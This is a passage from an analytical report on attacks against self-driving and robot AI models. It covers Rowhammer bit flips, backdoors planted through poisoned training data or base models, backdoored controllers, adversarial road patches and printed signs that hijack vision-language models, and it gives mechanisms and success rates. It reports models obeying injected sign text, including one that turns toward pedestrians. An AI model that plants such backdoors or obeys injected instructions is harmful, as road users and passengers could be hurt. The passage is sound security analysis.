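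Earlier backdoor attacks of this kind had to flip tens or hundreds of chosen bits, which is very difficult because only some memory cells are vulnerable. Li, Meng and colleagues reduced the number to one with OneFlip, a method they presented in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

How much one bit matters depends on its place in the number. Take a weight of 0.75 in the common 32-bit format. Flipping different single bits can turn it into 0.875, −0.75, 1.5 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸. The last value would wreck the network immediately. OneFlip uses a moderate increase, such as 0.75 to 1.5, and combines it with a trigger that greatly strengthens the signal reaching that weight. In the researchers' illustration the signal is normally 0.1 and rises to 10 with the trigger. The altered weight then contributes:

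- without the trigger, 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15
- with the trigger, 10 × 1.5 = 15

The first contribution is too small to affect most answers, while the second is usually large enough to make the network give the attacker's chosen answer. Li and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

| Network and images | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost after the flip, in percentage points | Triggered images put in the attacker's category |
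|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, everyday objects in 10 categories | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| VGG-16, German traffic signs in 43 categories | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, objects in 100 categories | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ViT-B-16, objects in 1,000 categories | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

The attack requires both the flip and the trigger. For the traffic-sign network, the trigger alone produced the attacker's answer 4.57 per cent of the time, and the flip alone 3.27 per cent. Finding a suitable bit and trigger for that network took about two hours of computation before the attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) extends the result to quantized models, which store weights as small integers to save memory, and reports an average success rate of 98.9 per cent.

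None of these networks drives a car. The traffic-sign classifier comes closest, but it would be only one part of a perception model. The experiments did not include a car, and George Mason University (2025), where the researchers work, says the team is looking only at images for now. The university introduced the result with a story about a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because the attack makes it see a speed limit sign instead.

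### Whether OneFlip's conditions hold in a vehicle

In the paper, Li and colleagues conclude that the practical risk "remains low", because the attacker must know the model's weights and run a program on the same physical machine. But SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* quotes Qiang Zeng, who led the work, as saying that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources. He says the weights are easy to obtain because large companies often publish or sell their models. He points to shared cloud servers, and to web browsers on desktops and phones, as ways to run a program on the same machine.

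Neither of Zeng's arguments applies well to a robotaxi. Driving companies mostly keep their weights secret, although openpilot's are public. An attacker who buys a car may still be able to extract the weights from its computer. Wang, Tang and colleagues also studied this type of attack in *Tossing in the Dark*, on "gray-box" models, which the attacker knows only in part. Secrecy helps, but developers should not rely on it alone.

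Sharing the machine is probably the harder condition to meet, because a driving computer does not need to run other customers' programs or a web browser. An attacker could still get code onto it, for instance through a malicious third-party component. An attacker who also gains root access can overwrite the weights directly and has little use for Rowhammer. Rowhammer is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who can run a program on the computer but does not have permission to change the model.

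Model updates are another obstacle for the attacker. Li and colleagues retrained their networks for five more rounds, then let the attacker try neighbouring bits in the same weights. For the traffic-sign network, the average success rate was about 5 per cent, but the best combination of weight and trigger still achieved 99.06 per cent. An update would therefore defeat most prepared attacks, but not all. The attacker would have to find a combination that still worked, which is difficult in someone else's moving vehicle.

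Success also depends on the memory chips. Li and colleagues flipped bits in the DDR3 and DDR4 memory of two desktop computers. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first flips on a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs many neural networks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack could succeed on an NVIDIA workstation card even with error correction switched on, but did not test a vehicle computer. According to OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, NVIDIA's resulting guidance covers its systems-on-chip as well as its graphics cards. Vehicles use systems-on-chip, but guidance this broad does not establish that the automotive ones are vulnerable.

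On balance, the paper's conclusion that the practical risk is low fits driverless vehicles better than Zeng's later comment does. That could change if carmakers start running third-party apps on the same chip as the driving software.

### Altered weights in vehicle storage

Rowhammer affects working memory, so its effect normally ends when the computer loads a fresh copy of the weights, but a change to the data in storage can survive a restart. *A Deep Neural Network Attack Simulation against Data Storage of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), published in an SAE journal, analyses threats to an autonomous vehicle's data storage and simulates changes to the weights of three algorithms for traffic-sign classification and lane assistance.

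A single flipped bit could reduce classification accuracy to less than 10 per cent. The damage depended on the bit's position within the number, the layer containing that number and whether the bit changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where one flip can turn 0.75 into either 0.875 or an extremely large number.

Kim and colleagues' attack is of a different kind from OneFlip. They showed how little an attacker needs to change to disable a network, which is much easier than controlling one. A traffic-sign network that gets more than nine signs in ten wrong will fail almost any test, and the vehicle's behaviour would probably reveal the fault within minutes. Kim and colleagues worked in simulation, so their result does not show that anyone could make the change in a real vehicle's storage, or that the vehicle would load the file afterwards.

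### Driving software and robots in 2026

The experiment by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing an altered control model in traffic. They flipped two bits in Supercombo and let openpilot drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. Unlike in the 2020 work with recorded images, the network's mistakes affected what happened next on the road. The car started at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and faced one of four situations, including a curve, a stopped vehicle and another car cutting in.

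Because the network has so many weights, the choice of which bits to flip matters greatly. By one earlier count, a production driver-assistance system has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip. The researchers ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted trajectory, then searched the top 100 for bits that would shift the trajectory in a chosen direction. They activated the altered network when the car was already in a risky position, such as close behind another vehicle.

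| Bits flipped | Runs with a forward collision | Runs with a side collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random within the 20 most influential weights | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two found by the search | 24.5% | 61.0% |

Timing mattered less than the choice of bits. The car crashed in 80.5 per cent of runs when the researchers activated the selected bit flips at a random moment, compared with 85.5 per cent when they waited for a risky position. However, the random moments all came while the car was moving fast and closing on the vehicle ahead, so they were not typical of driving in general.

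In real use, openpilot's driver could intervene but might not have much time. When the bit flips pushed the car to the right, it left its lane after 1.32 seconds and crashed after 2.93 seconds. The method also worked on the newer openpilot 0.10.3, although the researchers had to search for new bits and tested only two of the situations. In those tests, 27.5 per cent of runs ended in a forward collision and none in a side collision.

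The researchers changed the bits in software and left tests on real vehicles to future work. They designed the method to study both deliberate faults and accidental ones, such as those caused by cosmic radiation. They showed how badly a driving network can behave after a tiny change, but not that an attacker could make that change in a car. Such an attack would also be hard to conceal, since a car that crashes within seconds of the change will attract investigators.

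Robot research has gone further. Vision-language-action models mostly control robot arms, but they resemble end-to-end driving networks because they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Gao and colleagues found that flipping three selected bits reduced one model's success rate on simulated tasks from 88 per cent to zero over 50 attempts, while flipping 300 random bits left it at 80 per cent. Models that build each movement through a series of small refinements took roughly 100 to 300 flips to break. How a driving model produces its trajectory may therefore affect how easily someone can sabotage it.

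They also tried the attack on a real robot arm. With 100 selected flips in the model, the arm failed all 20 attempts. It succeeded in 14 of 20 with the unaltered model and 16 of 20 with random flips. The researchers again made the flips in software, and they do not claim that an attacker could physically cause so many.

The other advance is making a model fail under a chosen condition without retraining it. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 68 bit flips to make two robot models fail when a particular object was in view. The flips stayed fixed afterwards and needed no live link. In simulation, the attack success rate was between 90.22 and 100 per cent, and success at normal tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. This is close to what the attacker described earlier would want, because the failure stays hidden until the model recognises the object.

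The backdoor was imperfectly concealed, though. The robot mostly worked normally around objects whose colour was clearly different from the trigger's, but with one similar colour its success rate fell to between 65 and 83 per cent. A vehicle on public roads would meet far more varied objects than a robot arm at a table, so a backdoor like this might well be triggered by accident and draw attention to the change before the attacker used it.

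## Hidden behaviour planted before the model is delivered

Comparing the model on the vehicle with the approved file can reveal a change made on board, but not a backdoor planted before the developer approved the model. The developer's signature confirms only that the file is the one the developer meant to send. The attacker can also use training to teach the network hidden behaviour alongside normal driving.

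*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is an early account of backdoors as a supply-chain risk. The attack adds a fixed pattern to some training images and gives them a label the attacker has chosen. Researchers still use it as a baseline for newer attacks.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can add or alter some of the training examples so that the developer's own training teaches the model the hidden behaviour. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues) describes how an attacker could do this to a carmaker by tampering with the devices that record data in its test vehicles, or by corrupting data from an outside supplier. Neither method requires access to the carmaker's training computers. However, the attacker has little control over what the developer does with the poisoned examples, which may be discarded or relabelled.

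A backdoor can also come from a reused base model. Developers often fine-tune a large model from another organisation, which means they train it further on their own data. Every product built on a compromised base model may inherit the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls the base model before its release but never sees the users' data and cannot change the model afterwards.

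Finally, the attacker can interfere with the training process. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a malicious employee or malware on the training servers could do this. Interfering with training requires the deepest access but gives the attacker the most control, because they can change the goal of the training as well as the examples.

### Why ordinary tests can miss it

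Training normally adjusts the weights to make the model's error on its examples as small as possible. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a second error to the first:

total error = (error on normal inputs) + λ × (error on triggered inputs)

Zhou and colleagues train their compromised model with a loss that is the sum of two terms. The first compares the model's output with the correct output. The second, weighted by a number λ, compares it with the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present.

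An attacker who can only poison the data cannot set λ directly, but the share of poisoned examples has the same effect. If 4 per cent of the examples are poisoned, an ordinary average gives the normal examples a weight of 0.96 and the poisoned ones a weight of 0.04. This is equivalent to a λ of 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.042.

Such a small weight can be enough because normal examples may do nothing to oppose the hidden behaviour. Take the two-input steering network from the flipped-sign example and add a third input, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

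steering = (−4 × offset) + (−0.5 × heading) + (w₃ × trigger)

Say the attacker wants the vehicle to steer 10 degrees further to the right than it should whenever the trigger appears. Training on the poisoned examples sets w₃ to 10. If the vehicle is half a metre to the right of the lane centre and points 2 degrees to the right, the output is:

- without the trigger, −2 − 1 + (10 × 0) = −3
- with the trigger, −2 − 1 + (10 × 1) = 7

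The vehicle correctly steers 3 degrees to the left without the trigger, but steers 7 degrees to the right and leaves the lane with it. Every normal example multiplies w₃ by zero, so the first error term is the same whether w₃ is 0 or 10.

A test on ordinary driving measures only that first term, which the attacker also tries to keep small. More of this testing will not expose the hidden behaviour unless the trigger happens to appear.

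A real network has no separate input for the trigger, so it must learn to detect the trigger in the camera image using weights that also do normal work. These two goals can conflict and reduce normal performance, though the loss may be very small. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign network in the conventional way, its average accuracy on normal images fell from 96.0 to 95.5 per cent, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to chance. The share of triggered images that it put in the attacker's category rose from 3.3 to 99.7 per cent.

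### VillainNet and the compromised subnetwork

VillainNet hides a backdoor in one small part of a SuperNet. A SuperNet is a network that contains many smaller subnetworks, which share its weights. Each subnetwork uses a different combination of layers and layer widths, and one SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ of them. A vehicle could switch from a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm to a smaller, faster one at higher speed in clear weather, without loading a new file.

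Oygenblik and colleagues wanted the backdoor to work only when the vehicle selected a particular subnetwork. This is difficult because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers poisoned one medium-sized subnetwork in the conventional way, the backdoor also worked more than half the time in many of the others.

They solved this by changing the training goal. The target subnetwork still learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, but the other subnetworks learn to give the correct answer to the same triggered images. Training enforces the correct answer more strongly for subnetworks that differ more from the target. They tried measuring this difference by the amount of computation each subnetwork needs, by architecture and by the share of weights they have in common.

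The attacker must know the SuperNet's architecture and the rules the vehicle uses to select a subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues assume the attacker can learn both by reverse engineering. They acknowledge that anyone who does not know the system well would still find it hard to connect a subnetwork to a particular driving situation.

Researchers tested the attack on two SuperNets using two public image sets, one of everyday objects in ten categories and one of German traffic signs. They ran 12 tests on each set, targeting a different subnetwork or SuperNet each time. The attack succeeded on 93.6 to 99.9 per cent of triggered object images and 75.0 to 99.6 per cent of triggered traffic signs. The widely quoted success rate of 99 per cent is therefore close to the best result, and the weakest results came from the traffic signs, which are more relevant to driving.

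The backdoor mostly worked only in the targeted subnetwork, but in some object tests it also worked in subnetworks that were not targeted. In one test, it worked 99.4 per cent of the time in the smallest subnetwork. In another, it worked 72.3 per cent of the time in the largest.

Confining the backdoor makes it harder to find. A defender could detect conventional poisoning by testing any one subnetwork, but would have to test 66 on average to detect VillainNet, and 250 in the hardest case. The researchers identified the affected subnetworks by measuring their response to the trigger, which a real defender would not know. But a developer could focus on the subnetworks that its vehicle is programmed to select, which may be few.

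### What the university claimed

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the result in much stronger terms. The university claims that the attack is almost certain to succeed once triggered and gives attackers control of the vehicle. In its example, rain triggers the backdoor in a self-driving taxi, and the attackers hold the passengers hostage by threatening to crash the taxi.

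The experiments do not support this, because they involved no vehicle, driving simulator or steering. The networks sorted still images into categories, and an attack succeeded if the network put a triggered image in the category the attacker had chosen. Making a car misread a traffic sign could be dangerous, but the attack changes only how the sign is classified. The car may also have a map, other sensors and planning software that limit the effect of the error.

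The taxi example also leaves out the attacker's pattern. Rain might cause the vehicle to select the compromised subnetwork, but in the tests the image had to contain that pattern too.

VillainNet applies only to SuperNets, although Georgia Tech also claims that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. Oygenblik and colleagues tested it only on SuperNets built with one framework, Once-for-All, and the university names no vehicle that uses a SuperNet. It calls the 66-fold increase in checking infeasible, but a company with the resources to train a driving model could probably run 66 tests instead of one. The harder problem is that existing tests may not find an unknown trigger even in the right subnetwork.

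### Backdoors in robots that move

Zhou and colleagues point out that a backdoor's effect on a moving machine can weaken or disappear over a long task as the machine responds to its new position. Experiments with vision-language-action models are therefore a better guide to driving than tests on recorded images.

Most earlier backdoors in these models only made the robot fail. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make it carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Their backdoor, BackdoorVLA, activates only when an object is in view and a phrase is in the instruction. They poisoned 4 per cent of the training demonstrations. They counted an attempt as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's sequence.

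In simulation, the attack succeeded 58.4 per cent of the time on average across three models. Success rates ranged from 100 per cent on one set of tasks to 10 per cent on another. The average rose to 66.7 per cent when the phrase alone was the trigger and fell to 46.2 per cent with the object alone. The object-only figure is more relevant to a driving model that takes no written instructions.

In a later test on a real robot arm, the attack worked in 50 per cent of trials. Without the trigger, the compromised model completed its normal task 60 per cent of the time.

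Li and colleagues also tested TabVLA, an earlier backdoor that makes the robot open its gripper. Zhou and colleagues tested BadVLA, an earlier backdoor that makes the robot fail, and INFUSE, their own attack on base models. The table compares simulated and physical results for the same model or a close variant, but the tasks differed.

| Backdoor | Intended effect | Clean fine-tuning after the attack | Success in simulation | Success on a robot arm |
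|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA | The robot opens its gripper | No | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | The robot performs the attacker's sequence | No | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| BadVLA | The robot fails its task | Yes | 31.7% | 36.6% |
| INFUSE | The robot fails its task | Yes | 95.3% | 79.8% |

Backdoors differ in how well they carry over from simulation to reality. TabVLA lost most of its effect on the real arm, while BackdoorVLA and BadVLA worked about as well as they had in simulation. The simulated results were not a reliable guide to the physical ones, so testing a driving backdoor only in a simulator may not show how well it would work in a real vehicle.

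### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

When a company adapts someone else's base model, training on its own clean data often removes any backdoor at least partly. Li and colleagues found that BadVLA succeeded almost every time in the AttackVLA simulations, where nobody retrained the models afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that it succeeded in less than a third of cases on one of the same models after clean fine-tuning.

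INFUSE is designed to survive fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They put the backdoor only in the parts that barely changed. It still worked 95.3 per cent of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 42.2 per cent for a backdoor spread across the whole network.

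On the real arm, even an uncompromised model completed only 29.3 per cent of the tasks. The model with the backdoor completed 28.3 per cent without the trigger and about 5 per cent with it. The attack's 79.8 per cent success rate comes from comparing these completion rates. It means that the trigger stopped most of the few tasks the robot could otherwise do, not that the attacker controlled the arm four times out of five.

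Neither project found a simple defence that stopped the attack and left the model usable. Zhou and colleagues compressed the camera images, added noise to them and reset up to a fifth of the network's modules, but INFUSE still succeeded at least 87.5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues completely blocked BackdoorVLA by adding a protective text to every instruction, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks.

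Driving companies reuse large models, as Waymo does with Gemini, so a backdoor that survives retraining is a plausible concern. However, a driving company would probably retrain a base model far more heavily than these researchers did, and may add new parts that change how the old ones behave. Robot experiments cannot show whether a backdoor would survive that. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also studies backdoors in a driving model, but a vision-language model does not necessarily control the vehicle.

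### A backdoor in the controller below the model

Even if the control model is clean, the conventional control routine that follows the model's trajectory may contain a backdoor. Burbano and colleagues planted such a backdoor in work presented at USENIX Security 2026.

Earlier researchers had planted backdoors in networks for lane detection, lidar perception, trajectory prediction and decision-making. Burbano and colleagues knew of none in low-level controllers, which contain no neural network. They chose two common types. A PID controller adds up three responses to an error, such as the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead:

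command = (K₁ × error) + (K₂ × accumulated error) + (K₃ × rate of change of the error)

The three K values are called gains. The other type, an LQR controller, can combine several measurements, such as distance and relative speed, using gains that balance accuracy against effort. Engineers often calculate the gains from recorded driving, so someone who alters the recordings can alter the gains.

A controller that always drove badly would fail its tests, so Burbano and colleagues make it overreact only when the car ahead speeds up and slows down at a chosen rhythm. The controller otherwise behaves normally. At that rhythm, its corrections grow until it can no longer control its distance from that car, much as a child on a swing goes higher when pushed at the right intervals.

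Small changes to the data used to build a controller can plant hidden behaviour in it. In one analysis of a lane-keeping controller, researchers altered a tenth of the data, changing each of those values by no more than 0.1 per cent of the largest value. The resulting controller amplified the chosen frequency by up to 7.96 decibels, or about 2.5 times.

The attacker must know how the carmaker calculates the gains, have a mathematical model of the vehicle, and alter the data before the calculation. Someone must later produce the rhythm on the road by driving a nearby car or placing patches that disturb lane detection. This makes the attack harder to carry out on many vehicles at once than a backdoor that responds to a common object.

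The researchers tested adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in the CARLA simulator, and a simplified form of cruise control on small robotic vehicles.

| Test | Without the backdoor | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cruise control, accelerations up to 3 m/s² | No crashes | Crashes in 33% of runs (PID) and 78% (LQR) |
| Simulated cruise control, accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s² | No crashes | Crashes in all runs |
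| Simulated lane keeping | Car does not cross the lane line | 62% of the car's width crosses the line (PID) and 43% (LQR) |
| Small robots, speed changes of 0.25 m/s | No crashes | Crashes in 50% of runs |
| Small robots, speed changes of 0.5 or 0.75 m/s | No crashes | Crashes in all runs |

The lane-keeping figures measure how far the car strayed and are not success rates. The researchers chose a disturbance just strong enough to bring the clean car to the lane line, so its score of zero was partly due to the test's design.

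The cruise-control result is stronger because the same manoeuvre caused crashes only with the compromised controller. In one run, the two cars collided at a speed difference of about 19 km/h, while the attacker's car, further ahead, was not involved. The simulated victim had no anomaly detection and took no evasive action, either of which might have prevented some crashes. On a real road, a driver could also brake, because cruise control and lane keeping are driver-assistance functions.

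The robot tests provide physical evidence, but on a very small scale. The robots travelled at 1 metre per second and were meant to stay between 0.7 and 1.5 metres apart. The researchers calculated the compromised controller and installed it themselves, so they did not test whether poisoned data would get past a carmaker's checks.

One test checked whether Acero, an existing tool that searches for manoeuvres by other cars that cause a crash, could find the backdoor. In 30 runs on each controller, it found no crash with the LQR controller and one with the PID controller. Acero always chooses the action that brings the cars closest to a collision at that moment, but this attack has to let the gap grow first. The result therefore shows a weakness in one search method. An engineer who calculated the controller's response at every frequency would probably see the peak. That calculation is much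 easier for a controller with a handful of gains than for one with millions of weights.

Burbano and colleagues propose two defences for use while the carmaker calculates the gains. One penalises large values in the calculation. It reduced the peak in three of the four controllers, but in the LQR cruise controller the peak stayed at 14.31 decibels, or about a fivefold amplification.

The other defence, for LQR controllers, is a method of finding gains that perform well on the recorded data and keep the amplification below a set limit even if an attacker has altered that data. In simulation it suppressed the peak and left the response close to that of a clean controller. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes are no larger than the engineers assumed. It also requires linear equations for the vehicle and its controller, so it cannot be applied directly to a neural control model.

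## How misleading signs and prompts differ from a changed model

An attacker can mislead an unchanged model with just a marking on the road or a sign beside it, without breaking into the vehicle or the developer's systems. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evasion attack.

Any network that finds lanes or objects in a vehicle's camera images can make a mistake when someone alters the scene, even without adding words, but only a model that interprets language can follow a written instruction. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 categories has no category for "ignore the pedestrians", so a sign with those words could at worst make it choose the wrong one.

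### Road markings and patches

In its 2019 research on a Tesla Model S, Tencent Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The car, steering itself in lane-keeping mode, misidentified the stickers as a continuation of the lane line on its right and headed into the oncoming lane.

The team also tried to hide a real lane line, but this worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected that real lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many worn and covered ones. They then guessed, correctly, that a network this good at finding faint lines might also detect a false one. The car ran software from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about current Teslas.

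In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed patches that looked like dirty road repairs, for roads that already had clear lane lines, and tested them on openpilot's lane centering. Fooling one camera frame has almost no effect because the system limits steering changes to 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. The steering can change by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which moves a car at 72 km/h about 0.3 millimetres sideways. The patch has to keep working as the car moves and its view changes, so the researchers calculated how each steering error would alter the following frames.

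An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the assumed average reaction time of a driver. Across 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5 per cent of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average. The success rate fell from 100 per cent with patches 36 metres long to 66 per cent with patches 12 metres long.

The researchers added the patches digitally to recorded images and photographed a printed road and patch at one-twelfth scale with openpilot's own camera. They never drove a real car over a real patch, but they did drive a Toyota Camry running openpilot while feeding it false lane detections in software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

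These driver-assistance systems relied on a camera to find the lane. A robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map has other ways to tell where the lane is. Still, the lane-centering attack shows why an attentive driver may not be enough of a safeguard. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also note that fooling a model does not always make the vehicle fail, partly because of physical limits on how fast it can steer or brake.

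### Written instructions

Prompt injection began as a problem for chatbots, which may follow instructions hidden in a document they were only supposed to summarise. A vehicle can encounter such instructions through its cameras. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has acknowledged that these attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, because language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

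A vehicle cannot ignore all text, because some of it is there for safety. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "turn right" sign, which could direct traffic around a roadblock, mark the entrance to a car park or lead a vehicle off a cliff. The model receives all three signs as pixels, with no record of who put them there. A model that obeys every sign because it may otherwise hit a roadblock can also be misdirected by a malicious one.

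Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they either missed useful signs or followed harmful ones. Six existing defences made the models ignore too many useful signs. The researchers' own defence separates reading the scene from deciding what to do. They report that it kept more than 95 per cent of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 per cent. Their main tests involved image editing and household tasks, so the results could differ for driving.

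Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a particular commercial vehicle is vulnerable to this attack. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi describe their end-to-end systems as capable of humanlike reasoning, but that does not show that the systems follow written words. Waymo (2026) says that its vision-language model gives the driving system high-level "hints" and is too slow for real-time control. A misleading sign would probably have to influence the vehicle through those hints, and the resulting trajectory would still have to pass Waymo's validation layer.

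Text can also reach a model without passing through a camera. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests driving models that take written input alongside images, and corrupts only the text. An attacker would need access to the software that supplies that text, so this is closer to a break-in than to holding up a misleading sign.

### CHAI

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), tested whether visible instructions could hijack vehicles and drones. This work is separate from BADControl, which concerns controller backdoors. The researchers used one language model to propose short phrases, kept those that most often changed the target model's decision, and then searched for the colours that worked best. The attacker does not need the target's weights, but must be able to query the model in advance and know its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

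The tests covered three tasks and a small robotic car:

- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM received six photographs from a car's cameras and chose an action, such as braking or turning left.
- In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops.
- In the tracking task, a drone had to find a particular police car.
- The robotic car faced another robot in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. The attacker's printed sign was an instruction to go on.

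Burbano and colleagues used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the results come from images that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
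| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the other robot | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The InternVL results are weaker than they look, because in the driving task the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present. The sign added only about 18 percentage points. The effect on GPT-4o was much larger, which the researchers attribute to that model's better reading of text. The paper's summary also reports a success rate of up to 95.5 per cent for tracking, but the highest figure in its results tables is 92.5 per cent.

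In one driving example, the model correctly chose to brake for crossing pedestrians. With the sign in view, it still recognised the pedestrians but chose to turn left, and its output gave following the traffic signals as the reason. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand them.

When GPT-4o chose a landing site, misleading signs often failed unless both their wording and their colours were optimised. A poorly chosen phrase in the best colours succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time, better phrases in plain colours 25.5 per cent, and signs with both optimised 72.8 per cent. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* says that nobody yet fully understands why appearance makes such a difference.

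Most of the tests measured success by the model's output, not by a vehicle's movement. The driving task used recorded photographs and the robotic-car test used photographs from the robot's camera, so neither result is a crash rate. The exception was a simulated drone flight, in which the model's choice determined where the drone landed. It landed on the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs with the sign and always on the safe one without it. The models had no special training for driving, and DriveLM has no independent layer like Waymo's. The results are good evidence that a vision-language model may obey a sign, but not that a robotaxi would drive into a crowd because of one.

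Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80 per cent in physical tests with commands such as stopping and turning, though the text had to be larger to work from further away. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested wearable devices and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant, so a better model may not solve the problem by itself.

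### Steering a vehicle along another route

Most attacks on a vehicle's cameras are meant to cause a crash or a sudden swerve. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to take the vehicle to a different destination while it keeps driving normally. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. The screen shows one of several computer-generated patterns, each designed to change the victim's steering by a certain amount. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and software changes the pattern whenever the victim drifts from the attacker's route.

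This feedback matters because the individual patterns are unreliable. After the pattern changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only about three-quarters of the time, but the software could correct the errors.

SimLingo and TCP are end-to-end driving models, but only SimLingo processes language. In tests in the CARLA simulator, the attack brought the victim within 6 metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each model. The patterns do not depend on the victim reading anything, so removing the language model from a vehicle would not protect it from this attack.

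Across both models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction, but only 20 of 26 on longer routes with three. It also failed in 3 of 14 weather and lighting conditions, because heavy rain blurred the screen or low sun changed its colours. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successes from 13 to 9 of 14 routes. These counts overstate the protection, because in the four additional failures the victim still completed 98 or 99 per cent of the attacker's route.

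The attacker needs the weights of the victim's model or a similar one. Patterns made for one version of TCP mostly worked on two others, so the attacker may not need an exact copy. The attacker's car must also stay in front of the victim throughout. It switches the screen off at red lights and stop signs, and the victim goes back to driving normally.

Sun and colleagues did not show that anyone could kidnap a robotaxi passenger this way. Their physical test used a small indoor car programmed to go straight. Patterns on a phone screen steered it left by 20.5 degrees on average and right by 10 to 13 degrees, but did not take it to a destination. Both simulated vehicles relied mainly on a front camera. Sun and colleagues suggest checking the camera against maps, satellite positioning and other sensors, which many driverless vehicles already carry. A fleet operator that tracks its vehicles might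 also notice one leaving its route. Extra sensors do not fully solve the problem, because in earlier studies that Sun and colleagues cite, researchers misled cameras and lidar together.

### Five cases compared

An attacker who uses a sign needs the least access but usually has to be near the vehicle or leave something on its route. The other four cases require access to the vehicle's systems or to the model's supply chain.

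| Case | Access needed | Duration | Vehicles reached | Evidence left | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sign or prompt | A place in the camera's view, and often a similar model for preparation | While the sign is in view | Any susceptible vehicle that passes | Camera recordings, if the vehicle keeps them; weights match the approved file | Remove the sign, then make the system more resistant |
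| Forged command | Code on the driving computer, or access to the vehicle network | While the forging continues | Usually one at a time, repeatable through a shared flaw | Commands that differ from the model's output | Remove the attacker's program or device and fix the flaw |
| Weight tampering on board | Write access to storage or memory, or a way to disturb the memory | Until restart if in memory; until an update or check if in storage | Usually one at a time | Weights that differ from the approved file, though a restart can erase the difference | Reload the approved weights and close the route in |
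| Replaced model | Write access and a compatible model; for a whole fleet, the update service and usually the signing key | Until someone restores the approved model | One vehicle or a whole fleet | A file that differs from the developer's record, even if its signature is valid | Restore the approved model and replace any stolen key |
| Planted backdoor | Training data, a base model or the training process | Until retraining or a new model removes it; active only with the trigger | Every vehicle that receives the model | Weights match the approved file; training records may show the source | Find the source, retrain or replace the model, and update the fleet |

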